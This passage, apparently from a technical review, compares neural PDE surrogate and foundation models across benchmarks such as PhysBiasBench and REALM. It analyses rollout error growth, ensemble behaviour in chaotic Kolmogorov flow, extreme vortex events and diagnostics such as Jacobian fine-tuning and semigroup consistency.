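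The next table compares two medium-sized pretrained models on the seen combinations, with the equal mixture. The ten-frame errors are the published first-frame errors multiplied by the published amplifications.

| Equation | DPOT, first frame | DPOT, ten frames | DPOT, PDEBias | MORPH, first frame | MORPH, ten frames | MORPH, PDEBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher–KPP | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
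| Gray–Scott | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Swift–Hohenberg | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.093 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| Burgers | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.065 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 0.053 | 0.20 | 3.33 | 0.091 | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.088 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Decaying turbulence | 0.013 | 0.07 | 1.14 | 0.090 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Wave | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.060 | 1.33 | 2.48 |

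Even under familiar conditions, a single model's error varies by one to two orders of magnitude between equations. PDEBias describes the pattern of a model's errors across equations, but it does not show which model is better. For example, on Kolmogorov flow, DPOT's PDEBias is more than twice MORPH's, but its error is only a quarter as large.

Much of the unevenness comes from the equations. With these settings, the Fisher–KPP population cannot grow by more than about 4% between two stored frames, so even a persistence forecast, which repeats the last frame, would start with a small error. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is chaotic and amplifies any error. A model with the right law but limited precision would still have a PDEBias below 1 on Fisher–KPP and probably a higher one on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

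Comparing two models on the same equation removes this difficulty. DPOT's ten-frame error on the wave equation is about 0.04, so five input frames and the available training data are enough for a good forecast. MORPH's error is about 35 times as large, which is worse than forecasting zero everywhere. The difference comes from the model or its training. It could reflect a gap in physical knowledge, but an unsuitable architecture or learning rate could also cause it.

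### What the first frame predicts

Across the 160 pairs of model variant and equation, first-frame error had a rank correlation of 0.86 with ten-frame error and 0.04 with amplification, which is the ten-frame error divided by the first-frame error. Chu and colleagues conclude that early accuracy and stability are different abilities, and the low correlation with amplification supports this. But the high correlation with ten-frame error means that a short forecast is still a good guide to a longer one. Both results are possible because first-frame errors vary by a larger factor (0.002 to 0.37) than amplifications (0.9 to 31.5), so they largely determine the ranking by ten-frame error.

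Some of the 0.86 correlation arises because some equations are harder than others. For the 20 variants on the wave equation alone, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.6. An engineer who chose a model for waves by its first-frame error could therefore choose badly. For example, the medium pretrained MORPH had a lower first-frame error than the corresponding Poseidon (0.06 against 0.10), but its ten-frame error was 11 times as high.

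Error amplification is hard to interpret without the first-frame error, because a model that starts with a large error can't amplify it as much. If a field averages to zero, a forecast of the right size but with no relation to the truth has a relative error of about 1.4. Poseidon trained from scratch started at 0.37 on the wave equation, so it could not amplify its error more than about fourfold unless its output also grew too large. Across the five models, Poseidon had the lowest mean amplification (2.09) and the highest mean first-frame error (0.072), while DPOT had more than twice the amplification (4.34) and the lowest first-frame error (0.019).

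Error amplification does not always point to a fault in the model. If each step adds the same error and nothing magnifies it, the tenth frame has ten times the error of the first, and the average over ten frames is 5.5 times the first. Chaos adds further growth. The medium pretrained DPOT amplified its error 6.9-fold on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation but only 2.1-fold on the Burgers equation, where viscosity damps disturbances. Determining how much of the growth comes from the model and how much from the equation requires splitting the rollout error into its sources. MORPH's 22-fold growth on the wave equation points more clearly to the model, because that equation is not chaotic and simple accumulation would explain only about 5.5-fold growth.

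Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, followed such errors over longer rollouts. They fine-tuned DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and a newer model, Walrus, on seven systems and compared them with two ordinary networks trained from scratch. Six systems had at most 64 training trajectories each. The seventh had up to 1,024, and its runs were too short for a long rollout. For the other six, the researchers computed the error over forecast frames 10 to 20 and again over the full run, to frame 55 or 100. They divided each error by the spatial variation of the true field, so a uniform field with the right mean would score about 1.

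The full-run error was higher than the short-run error in 140 of 144 cases, and the median ratio of full-run to short-run error was 2.04. Scores were below 1 in 104 cases over the short interval and in 53 over the full run. In 12 cases the full-run score exceeded 10, although no short-run score did. With 16 training trajectories, GPhyT scored 0.52 over the short interval on a flow past a moving cylinder and about a trillion over the full run. On the flow past a fixed cylinder with 64 trajectories, GPhyT and a Fourier neural operator (a network that processes the field as a sum of waves) had nearly the same short-run scores, 0.0054 and 0.0043. Over the full run, GPhyT scored 0.69 and the Fourier neural operator scored 0.015.

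Pretraining still helped in most of these tests. The best fine-tuned model beat both networks trained from scratch in 26 of 30 short-run comparisons and 21 of 24 full-run ones. This somewhat favours the pretrained group, since it compares the best of four models with the best of two. Park and colleagues also warn against interpreting their growth ratio on its own. A fifth pretrained model, VICON, had a median ratio of only 1.38 because its forecasts were already poor at the start.

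### New time steps

New time steps did more damage than new starting states in PhysBiasBench. With the equal mixture, the median ShiftDamage was 1.9 for new time steps alone, 1.3 for new starting states alone, and 1.6 when both were new. The mean for new time steps was 4.8.

The mean ratio of 4.8 is well above the median of 1.9 because some ratios divide by very small errors. Suppose a model's error rises from 0.004 to 0.04 on one equation and from 0.5 to 0.6 on another. The ratios are 10 and 1.2, with a mean of 5.6, but the average error has risen by only 27%. If better training then halves the smallest error to 0.002, the mean ratio rises to 10.6 although no forecast has become worse. The benchmark contains many such small errors, especially on Fisher–KPP. A typical decline is therefore closer to the median, which is also the ratio of the average errors (0.428 to 0.225). The mean reflects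 a minority of cases in which a very accurate model became much less accurate.

Those cases still matter because some of them are difficult to attribute to harder forecasting problems. On the wave equation, mean ShiftDamage was around 9 for both the longest and the shortest time steps, the two outer columns of the grid. A longer step makes forecasting harder because the wave moves further between frames, but a shorter step should make it easier, and a persistence forecast would improve. The five input frames also show how far the wave moves per frame, so a model that had learned the wave equation could adjust to a shorter step, while one that had learned how far waves usually move in its training data would overshoot. The 9 probably exaggerates the typical decline in accuracy because it is an average of ratios, but uneven difficulty does not explain why the error rises at all when the step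 gets shorter.

The training data also allow a possible shortcut, because simple starting states always come with short steps and complex ones with long steps. A model could therefore estimate the step from the complexity of the field without measuring any motion, much as the network in Geirhos and colleagues' example told stars from moons by their position. The new pairings break this link while keeping every step and complexity level within the training range. Average error rose by a quarter on these pairings, from 0.225 to 0.282. The rise is consistent with the shortcut but does not prove that the models used it, because a complex field with a short step may differ from the training data in other ways. Chu and colleagues measured only forecasts, not what the networks had learned internally.

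### More complex training data

The ratios can also be misleading when used to compare training mixtures. The table shows results for the mostly simple and mostly complex mixtures, averaged over all models and equations.

| Test combinations | Error, simple mixture | Error, complex mixture | Change in error | ShiftDamage, simple mixture | ShiftDamage, complex mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.240 | 0.224 | −6.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
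| New pairing | 0.298 | 0.283 | −5.0% | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| New start | 0.304 | 0.288 | −5.3% | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| New step | 0.436 | 0.424 | −2.8% | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Both new | 0.429 | 0.416 | −3.0% | 4.36 | 4.96 |

The error fell in every row, and ShiftDamage rose in every row except the first, where it is 1 by definition. Chu and colleagues take the rise as evidence that gains on familiar conditions carry over only partly to unfamiliar ones. The average errors support a milder version of this claim. The percentage improvement on new time steps was less than half that on seen combinations. But the ratio of the two average errors rose only from 1.82 to 1.89, while mean ShiftDamage rose by 15%. The complex mixture still had a slightly lower average error at new time steps.

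Almost all of this improvement came from switching away from the mostly simple mixture. The equal mixture already reached 0.225 on seen combinations and 0.428 on new time steps. Moving from the equal to the complex mixture mainly improved accuracy in some parts of the grid and reduced it in others. The error fell by 9.5% for complex fields with long steps and rose by 7.6% for simple fields with short steps.

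### Pretraining and model size

Pretraining made the average forecast over the whole grid worse in 15 of the 40 pairs of model and equation (37.5%). Six of those 15 involved MPP. The mean PretrainingGain was −2.3%, but it depends heavily on one pair. PretrainingGain can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. Halving an error counts as +50%, and doubling it counts as −100%. Poseidon's error on Fisher–KPP tripled, which gave a PretrainingGain of −199%. Without that pair, the mean would be about +2.7%.

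On the seen combinations, the effect of pretraining differed sharply between models. These are the mean ten-frame errors over the eight equations for networks of the same size, derived from the published tables:

| Model | Trained from scratch | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DPOT | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Poseidon | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPhyT | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| MPP | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| MORPH | 0.41 | 0.54 |

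Pretraining cut the errors of DPOT and Poseidon by more than half, so the overall average of −2.3% represents neither model. It also helped much more under familiar conditions than under new ones. On Fisher–KPP, pretraining lowered Poseidon's error by roughly a fifth on the seen combinations and raised it only on unseen ones, so a test set drawn the same way as the training set would have shown only the improvement.

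Size also had mixed effects. The large variant was the best of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of 40 pairs, but accuracy improved with each increase in size in only 18. The small network did better in a quarter of its comparisons with larger ones, and MORPH accounted for nearly half of those cases. Mean ShiftDamage on the combinations with new time steps was 3.24 for networks trained from scratch, 4.22 for small pretrained ones and 6.28 for large pretrained ones. Some of this increase again comes from the shrinking denominator.

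In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora (2026) tested two common explanations of how pretraining works: that it teaches relevant physics, and that any rich training task gives a network useful general features. They pretrained small networks on four one-dimensional equations and fine-tuned them on a fifth, Burgers. With 16 fine-tuning trajectories, the pretrained networks had an error of 0.186, about twice the 0.094 of a network trained from scratch. Tripling the fine-tuning time left both errors unchanged. Pretraining on an arbitrary smooth rule with no physical meaning gave 0.088, about the same as no pretraining, and pretraining on noise gave 0.79 or more. Neither explanation fits these results. Pretraining on related physics also raised the error on two other target equations, slightly for one and more than threefold for the other.

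Farazpay and Bora suggest that pretraining on related equations can leave a network's parameters where fine-tuning has trouble reaching a good solution. They present this as a plausible explanation, limited to a handful of source equations. Pretraining on more closely related equations may give different results. In *RD-JEPA* (2026), a network was pretrained on reaction–diffusion equations and then adapted to three equations left out of pretraining. It had lower errors on those three than the same architecture trained from scratch, whether one, five or ten trajectories were available for adaptation.

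Pretraining may also help less when the target is far from the pretraining data. Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, fine-tuned small versions of Poseidon and MORPH on simulations of explosive shocks in layered materials and of cracks spreading through tungsten. The models predicted the final state directly from the first frame, so errors could not build up over a rollout. Training from scratch gave at most about twice the error of fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. Earlier benchmarks of the two models had shown a larger advantage for pretraining. On the crack simulations, MORPH did better without pretraining. MORPH's developers reported this result, and it agrees with the model's losses in PhysBiasBench, although the task and physics were quite different.

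### The case made for GPhyT

In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026) make a much more optimistic case for GPhyT, a model they first presented in 2025. They want a model that needs no fine-tuning because it infers the dynamics from a few input frames, as a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They trained GPhyT on 1.8 terabytes of fluid and heat simulations, and varied the interval between frames from one to eight stored steps so that the model would have to infer the time scale from its input.

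On new data from familiar systems, GPhyT's median squared error for a single step was a seventh of DPOT's. Wiesner and colleagues then tested all the models on unfamiliar boundary conditions and on two systems absent from training, a supersonic flow past an obstacle and a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas. In rollouts of 24 steps, only GPhyT's overall median error stayed below 1, the error of a uniform field with the correct mean. They conclude that a network can learn general principles of physics from data rather than just memorise the patterns of particular datasets.

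PhysBiasBench fine-tunes every pretrained model, so it does not test this claim directly, but it does show that GPhyT's lead over DPOT depends on the test. On the seen combinations, the medium pretrained DPOT had a mean first-frame error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for GPhyT. GPhyT's sevenfold advantage in squared error corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 in relative L2 error, so DPOT led here by nearly the same margin.

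The evidence for inference from context is suggestive. Going from one input frame to two gave the largest improvement, as expected if the model uses its context. But a single frame contains no information about the interval to the next one, while two frames show how fast the fields are changing, so any forecaster that extrapolates recent change would also benefit. Staying below an error of 1 on unfamiliar systems is an advantage over the other models but a low standard for having learned the physics. Wiesner and colleagues say that no current model makes high-fidelity long forecasts, and that accuracy and stability would have to improve by orders of magnitude for engineering use.

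They report medians, which describe the usual forecast, because every model occasionally fails badly and those failures dominate the mean. Chu and colleagues take the mean of their ratios, which gives the failures a large weight, so the two papers would summarize even identical results quite differently.

### Reacting flows

PhysBiasBench uses only forms of relative L2 error, so it does not show whether a forecast gets a particular physical quantity right. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined such quantities with their benchmark, REALM, in *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows*. REALM contains 11 datasets of simulated fires, flames, rocket combustors and detonations, in which chemical reactions can run many orders of magnitude faster than the flow around them. Each simulation typically takes hundreds to thousands of processor hours. They trained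 more than a dozen kinds of network, including DPOT, separately on each dataset that suited the architecture.

In a detonation, a shock wave ignites the gas behind it and the burning gas drives the shock forward. Smaller waves run sideways along the front and collide at regular intervals, producing a pattern of cells. Cell size is important for assessing how the detonation behaves. Several networks reached a correlation above 0.8 with the reference simulation but failed to reproduce how the mean cell size changed over time. Mao and colleagues suggest that a misplaced main shock incurs a large penalty in training, so networks learn to track it first. Many followed the main front, but only a few reproduced the cells. Only a factorised version of the Fourier neural operator reliably kept both the cell pattern and the speed of the wave.

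If a forecast's correlation with the truth is 0.8, its root-mean-square error is at least 60% of the true field's standard deviation. In general, the minimum is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation, where $r$ is the correlation. The networks that missed the cells may therefore also have had large L2 errors, so the example is better evidence that a high correlation can hide this failure than that a low L2 error can. The detonation set also has only nine simulations, which cover three fuel mixtures and three temperatures.

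For a turbulent jet flame, the average error was informative. Structural similarity in one of the chemical fields fell over the rollout, closely tracking the rise in relative L2 error, and a network that did badly on one field usually did badly on the others. Rankings changed with the type of grid, however. DeepONet, which predicts point by point, struggled on all three two-dimensional sets with regular grids but had the lowest error on all five sets with irregular grids. Even so, its forecast for a three-dimensional rocket combustor made the flame too hot and too spread out, while most of the other networks reached a relative error of almost 1 within a few steps.

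## Neural solvers that score well on a chaotic flow with the wrong dynamics

The amplification ratios in PhysBiasBench do not show how much of a rollout's error growth comes from the surrogate and how much from the flow. A reference solver can separate the two because it can start from any state, including a wrong one the surrogate has reached. The local error is the difference between one solver step and the surrogate's step from that state.

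In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a chaotic flow. They also tested whether nearby starting states separate in neural solvers as they do in the flow, and whether rare, intense vortices form from the right starting states. Several networks with good forecast scores failed at least one of these tests.

### Kolmogorov flow and its ensembles

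Kolmogorov flow is a two-dimensional flow in a square whose opposite edges connect, so fluid that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. A steady force pushes the fluid left and right in alternating parallel bands, while viscosity slows it down. In the chaotic regime that Li and colleagues studied, the flow contains vortices that drift, stretch and occasionally become very intense.

The state of the flow is its vorticity, the local rate of rotation, on a grid of 128 by 128 points. This field determines all later states. The reference solver stores it at regular intervals, each counted as one step.

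Li and colleagues drew 512 starting states from an archive of the flow and used 416 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. Around each test state they built an ensemble of 256 slightly different states. They made each member by scaling down the difference between two other states in the archive and adding it to the test state, so the disturbance had a pattern typical of the flow. The reference solver then computed the true future of every member of each ensemble.

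The starting states here are known exactly, and the small differences between them serve only to test how a network responds to them. Weather forecasters, in contrast, run ensembles because they are uncertain about the present state of the atmosphere.

Sixteen network configurations took part, and the researchers dropped four with poor forecasts. The remaining twelve have between 7 and 12 million parameters, so size explains little of the difference between them. These are the ones that matter most below:

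- U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the field at several resolutions, in a version that receives one past frame (H1) and a version that receives four (H4);
- a Fourier neural operator (FNO) that receives ten frames and trained on ten-step rollouts;
- AFNO, a related network that also works with waves;
- DPOT, one of the five models in PhysBiasBench;
- PDE-Refiner and ACDM, which use random numbers to generate each new state.

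### Splitting the rollout error

Let $F$ be one step of the reference solver and $\hat F$ one step of the network. The true state at step $k$ is $x_k$, the network's state is $\hat x_k$, and the rollout error is $e_k=\hat x_k-x_k$. The next error is $\hat F(\hat x_k)-F(x_k)$. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat x_k)$, the solver's step from the network's own state, gives

$$e_{k+1}=\underbrace{F(\hat x_k)-F(x_k)}_{h_{k+1}}+\underbrace{\hat F(\hat x_k)-F(\hat x_k)}_{r_{k+1}}$$

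The inherited error $h$ is what becomes of the existing error under the true dynamics. The local error $r$ is what the network adds.

Suppose a forecast of a single number has an error of 1.0, which the true dynamics shrink to 0.6 over the next step. A network that adds a local error of 0.3 ends the step with an error of 0.9. Another network adds a larger local error of −0.5 but ends with an error of 0.1, because its local error happens to have the opposite sign and cancels most of the existing one. The second network has the better rollout score even though it made the worse prediction from its own state.

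For whole fields, it is easier to follow the squared error. Expanding $\lVert h+r\rVert^2$ and subtracting the old squared error gives

$$\lVert e_{k+1}\rVert^2-\lVert e_k\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert h_{k+1}\rVert^2-\lVert e_k\rVert^2}_{\text{propagation}}+\underbrace{\lVert r_{k+1}\rVert^2}_{\text{local}}+\underbrace{2\langle h_{k+1},r_{k+1}\rangle}_{\text{coupling}}$$

The angle brackets denote the product of the two fields, averaged over the grid. In the example, propagation contributes $0.36-1=-0.64$ for both networks. The first network adds a local term of 0.09 and a coupling term of 0.36, which brings the squared error from 1 to 0.81. The second adds 0.25 and −0.60, which brings it from 1 to 0.01. The local term is never negative, but the other two can be, so they can offset it.

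A rollout starts with no error, so the squared error at any later step is the sum of the terms up to that step. This sum is $G+J+C$, where $G$ is the total for propagation, $J$ for local error and $C$ for coupling. The identity is exact for errors of any size, whereas the split in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* holds only for small errors because it approximates the network's response as linear.

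### Low rollout errors with large local errors

U-Net H1 forecast much better than U-Net H4. Its median relative L2 error was 3.7% at step 20 and 67% at step 80, compared with 12.3% and 86% for H4. Yet H1 had the larger accumulated local error for almost all of the 48 starting states, so its advantage came from propagation and coupling.

The next table shows the split at step 20 for four other comparisons, averaged over the test cases.

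| Network | Squared error | Propagation $G$ | Local $J$ | Coupling $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| U-Net H4 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| AFNO (four frames) | 0.907 | 0.584 | 0.162 | 0.161 |

FNO's accumulated local error is six times that of U-Net H4, but its squared rollout error is less than a quarter of U-Net H4's. The two errors can also be high together, as in AFNO, which has the highest of both.

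Every error in a rollout begins as a local error, and the propagation term $G$ measures how it then grows or shrinks. By step 80, propagation accounts for nearly all of the squared error in all four networks, but this does not make the flow responsible for it. The reference dynamics are the same for every network, so differences in $G$ must come from the errors the networks introduce.

The pattern of those errors affects how long they last, because viscosity damps fine ripples quickly and broad ones slowly. In one time step of this flow, viscosity alone removes about 96% of a ripple with 40 waves across the square, but only about 3% of one with four waves. A network that adds fine ripples at every step would therefore have a large $J$, a $G$ that offsets most of it, and a good forecast. This could explain the results for FNO and U-Net H1, whose propagation terms were negative early in the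 rollout.

Li and colleagues argue that a good solver should, above all, have accurate local updates. A forecaster who needs only the next 80 steps could reasonably disagree and choose FNO, because its median error at step 80 was 32%, half that of the next best network.

### Sudden failure

The case for local accuracy is stronger for longer rollouts. FNO had the lowest rollout error of any network over the first 100 steps, but some of its forecasts blew up after step 140. Li and colleagues counted a forecast as blown up if its strongest vorticity exceeded ten times the highest value in the reference ensemble. This happened in three of the 48 test cases, and the worst case affected 50 of the 256 members.

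Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 members had almost the same rollout errors as the members that remained stable, but consistently larger local errors. A benchmark that stopped at step 100 would have ranked FNO first and not shown the failure, even if it had reported each member's rollout error separately.

Local error could be a useful warning because computing it does not require the true trajectory. A user could occasionally pause a long run and have the reference solver advance the network's current state by one step. The evidence for such a warning is still limited. The comparison covers one network and one group of nearby starting states, and the researchers sorted the members after they knew which ones had failed, rather than setting a threshold in advance and counting the false alarms.

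### Ensembles that contract

In a chaotic flow, the members of an ensemble should move apart. To test this, Li and colleagues subtracted the ensemble mean from each member, leaving only the differences between members. They then compared each network step with a reference step from the same 256 states.

Let $Y$ be the differences after the reference step and $R$ the differences between the members' local errors. After the network's step, the differences are $Y+R$. Let $X$ be the differences in the true ensemble, which the solver has run from the start. Two sums over a range of steps describe what the network does:

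$$D=\sum\left(\lVert Y+R\rVert^2-\lVert Y\rVert^2\right)\qquad T=\sum\left(\lVert Y+R-X\rVert^2-\lVert Y-X\rVert^2\right)$$

If $D$ is negative, the network's steps make the ensemble narrower than the true dynamics would make it. If $T$ is positive, they also move it further from the true ensemble.

Over the first 32 steps, $D$ was negative for most combinations of network and starting state. DPOT is the clearest case because the researchers could train a second version without the noise that its training inputs normally contain. The noise lowered the rollout error but made the ensemble too narrow. Over those 32 steps, $D$ was negative and $T$ positive, so the narrower ensemble was also less accurate.

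Li and colleagues suggest that training with noise can lead a solver to learn the wrong dynamics. It gives many slightly different inputs the same target, which teaches the network to ignore small differences. This helps when the differences are measurement errors, but in a chaotic flow a small difference in the present state leads to a real difference later. Training on long rollouts may have a similar effect, because it teaches the network to return a drifted state to the original trajectory, even though the drifted state has a different true future.

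Between steps 32 and 64, a more negative $D$ usually went with a smaller $T$: the networks that narrowed the ensemble most also brought it closer to the truth. Li and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. Part of it follows from the definitions, however, since

$$T-D=-2\sum\langle X,R\rangle$$

Once a network's ensemble is no longer related to the true one, the right-hand side is close to zero and $T$ nearly equals $D$. Any narrowing then reduces the mismatch. For example, two unrelated patterns of size 1 have a squared mismatch of 2, and halving one of them reduces it to 1.25, even though the patterns are no more alike. The later result is therefore weaker evidence about the networks than the early one, where narrowing and greater mismatch occurred together.

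For networks that use random numbers, the result also depends on whether the ensemble members share them. In the main tests, all members received the same numbers. When each member received its own, ACDM's ensemble at step 32 was typically 10.6 times as wide as the true one, compared with 0.81 times when they were shared. This check covered 12 of the test cases.

### The right spread in the wrong directions

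An ensemble can have the correct overall spread but vary in the wrong features of the flow. For instance, the true members might differ mainly in the position of one vortex, while a network's members differ by the same amount in the strength of another.

To compare the patterns, Li and colleagues used proper orthogonal decomposition, which finds the spatial pattern that accounts for the most variation between members, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. They kept enough patterns to cover 90% of the variation, which typically took about three in the middle of the forecasts.

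If both ensembles need $r$ patterns, and the columns of $U$ and $V$ contain them, the overlap is

$$O=\frac{1}{r}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (If the two ensembles need different numbers, both lists stop at the smaller one.) An overlap of 1 means that the two sets of patterns span the same space, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. With a single pattern each, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so two patterns at 45 degrees have an overlap of 0.5.

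Over steps 50 to 90, the typical results for four networks were:

| Network | Mean squared error | Width relative to true ensemble | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| U-Net H4 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| AFNO (four frames) | 3.54 | 1.30 | 0.03 |

U-Net H4's ensemble is only 5% too narrow and can be described with the right number of patterns, but the patterns are almost entirely wrong. Their overlap with the correct patterns is 0.07, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees.

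Two checks suggest that the low overlaps are real. The reference solver on a coarser grid gave much higher overlaps, so small numerical differences do not lower the measure much. The researchers also drew repeated samples of 256 members from a reference ensemble of 1,024. The overlap between these samples was again far above that of most networks, so the limited ensemble size does not explain the low overlaps.

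FNO is the exception, with roughly twice the overlap of PDE-Refiner. Although it later blew up, FNO was the best of the four networks at reproducing the directions in which nearby states separate. In the table, the networks rank in the same order by rollout error and by overlap. For these steps, the average error was a good guide to the directions, but the width of the ensemble gave no useful information about them.

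The order can change when a network trains on different data. Li and colleagues retrained these four networks on the same number of trajectories, but used groups of nearby starting states instead of many separate ones. With four trajectories from each of 104 starting regions, FNO's squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.35 while its overlap improved from 0.62 to 0.69. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be partly chance.

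### Extreme events that cancel out

An average over many starting states can also be right because opposite errors cancel. Li and colleagues defined an extreme event as a connected region of strong vorticity that rotates in one direction and covers at least 0.5% of the square. For each test case and time, the probability of an event is the fraction of the 256 ensemble members that contain one. This probability averaged 3.6% in the reference ensembles.

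They added up the overestimates of this probability (the excess) and the underestimates (the deficit) separately. The bias is the excess minus the deficit. All three appear below as percentages of the average reference frequency, over 240 steps.

| Solver | Bias | Excess | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solver on a 64 × 64 grid | −0.01% | 7.35% | 7.35% |
| U-Net H1 | +0.42% | 41.31% | 40.89% |
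| PDE-Refiner | +0.44% | 36.74% | 36.30% |
| U-Net H4 | −60.36% | 11.08% | 71.44% |
| U-Net H4, four frames at a time | +60.83% | 81.17% | 20.34% |

U-Net H1 predicts almost exactly the right number of events overall, with a bias of 0.42%, because an excess of 41.31% nearly cancels a deficit of 40.89%. It puts many of the events in the wrong cases or at the wrong times. This may be acceptable for estimating how often intense vortices occur over a long period, but not for warning that the present state will lead to one.

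The excess and deficit do not by themselves prove that a network forms vortices by the wrong mechanism. Most of the networks had relative errors above 60% by step 80, and the event counts continue to step 240. A network that has diverged from the true trajectory will produce events at the wrong times even if its vortices behave realistically. The coarse reference solver does much better partly because its error at step 80 is only 1%.

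In test case 1616, some nearby starting states led to an event that persisted throughout steps 90 to 100, while others led to none. Li and colleagues compared eleven configurations on these two groups, excluding FNO because it was unstable. Ten predicted no events in the group where the event persisted. The other, the U-Net that predicts four frames at a time, found every event in that group but also predicted events 70% of the time in the group that had none. No configuration reliably distinguished the two groups. This is only one case, so it doesn't establish how common the failure is.

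In another case, several networks kept a vortex of about the right peak strength but deformed it wrongly. AFNO's vortex stayed fairly round while the true one stretched, and the vortices predicted by DPOT and one version of U-Net stayed stretched after the true one had become rounder. A vortex's shape depends on how the surrounding flow pulls on it, so a forecast can look convincing and still get this interaction wrong.

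### From diagnosis to cause

These results all concern one flow, with one viscosity and one force. Except for DPOT's noise, Li and colleagues did not isolate the design or training choices that lead to wrong dynamics. Experiments on simpler chaotic equations have done more to separate possible causes.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, studied networks that magnify their own errors more than the physics does. They measured a network's one-step errors along the true trajectory and calculated the rollout error that would result if those errors grew as small disturbances do in the reference solver. The amplification ratio $\rho$ is the actual rollout error after one Lyapunov time divided by this calculated error. A ratio near 1 means that chaos accounts for the growth, while a ratio of 4 means that the network's own dynamics have made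 the error four times as large as chaos alone would.

One of their networks forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with a one-step error of 0.4%, but its error passed 50% within four steps. The equation's Lyapunov time is 57 of these steps, so at the average rate chaos would magnify an error by only about 7% in four steps. Four errors of 0.4% would then add up to less than 2%, so almost all of the error growth came from the network.

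Bangera and Gupta then tested the suspected cause by training the networks further to match the solver's Jacobian, which describes how it responds to small disturbances. Of the 34 trained networks with a ratio of at most 1.25, only one improved by more than 10%. All 20 networks with a ratio of at least 4 improved, with errors falling by an average factor of 8 for the smaller networks and 55 for the larger ones. This is good evidence that excess amplification caused most of the error in these 20 networks.

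The possible improvement depends on the ratio before and after retraining, $\rho$ and $\rho'$, and on the factor $\alpha$ by which retraining changes the one-step error:

$$\frac{\text{new rollout error}}{\text{old rollout error}}\approx\frac{\rho'}{\rho}\,\alpha$$

If retraining lowers the ratio from 8 to 1 but doubles the one-step error, the rollout error falls to a quarter of its previous value. If the ratio was already 1 and stays there, doubling the one-step error also doubles the rollout error.

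Adding noise to the training inputs worked about as well as matching the solver's response. Noise can lower rollout error either by removing amplification that the physics does not contain, as in these experiments, or by suppressing divergence that the physics does contain, as with DPOT. The rollout score improves in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the solver's response. The networks here had at most about 33,000 parameters and the equations had one spatial dimension, so the same remedy may work differently for Li and colleagues' much larger networks.

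The form of the network's output is another possible cause. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* compares 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Some predict the next state directly, while others, built like GPhyT, estimate the rate of change and compute the next state from it. The direct models strongly magnified small disturbances at each step. Because the others add only a small correction to the present state, disturbances hardly grew in them, and errors accumulated roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

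Error can grow this slowly even when the learned dynamics are wrong. At the finest scales, the learned rates of change responded about a million times more weakly than those in the true equation. The models were stable partly because they had not learned how fine ripples behave. The design also does not guarantee stability on other problems, since GPhyT's error grew enormously on the flow past a moving cylinder.

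### A consistency check without the solver

All of these tests require a reference solver that can start from arbitrary states. If only stored simulations are available, or rerunning the solver would take too much compute, one can still test a network that accepts different time steps by comparing its own predictions across step sizes.

If the rules of a system do not change with time and its state is complete, evolving it for three seconds gives the same result as evolving it for one second and then for two. Mathematicians call this the semigroup property. Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, turned it into a test. Let $G(u,t)$ be the network's forecast from state $u$ after time $t$. The semigroup error is

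$$E_{\text{sg}}=\frac{\lVert G(G(u,s),t)-G(u,s+t)\rVert_2}{\lVert G(u,s+t)\rVert_2}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose a network predicts that a ripple shrinks to 0.5 of its height after one second and to 0.3 after two. Applying the one-second forecast twice gives 0.25, so the semigroup error is $0.05/0.3$, or about 17%. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, and no reference solution was needed to discover this.

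Shikhman trained two kinds of network on the heat equation and the Burgers equation, each with and without a penalty for inconsistency. The rank correlation between semigroup error and rollout error was 0.635 across all test trajectories, but only 0.14 to 0.59 within each combination of equation and network. Part of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between the combinations, and semigroup error is less useful for predicting which of a given network's forecasts will go wrong.

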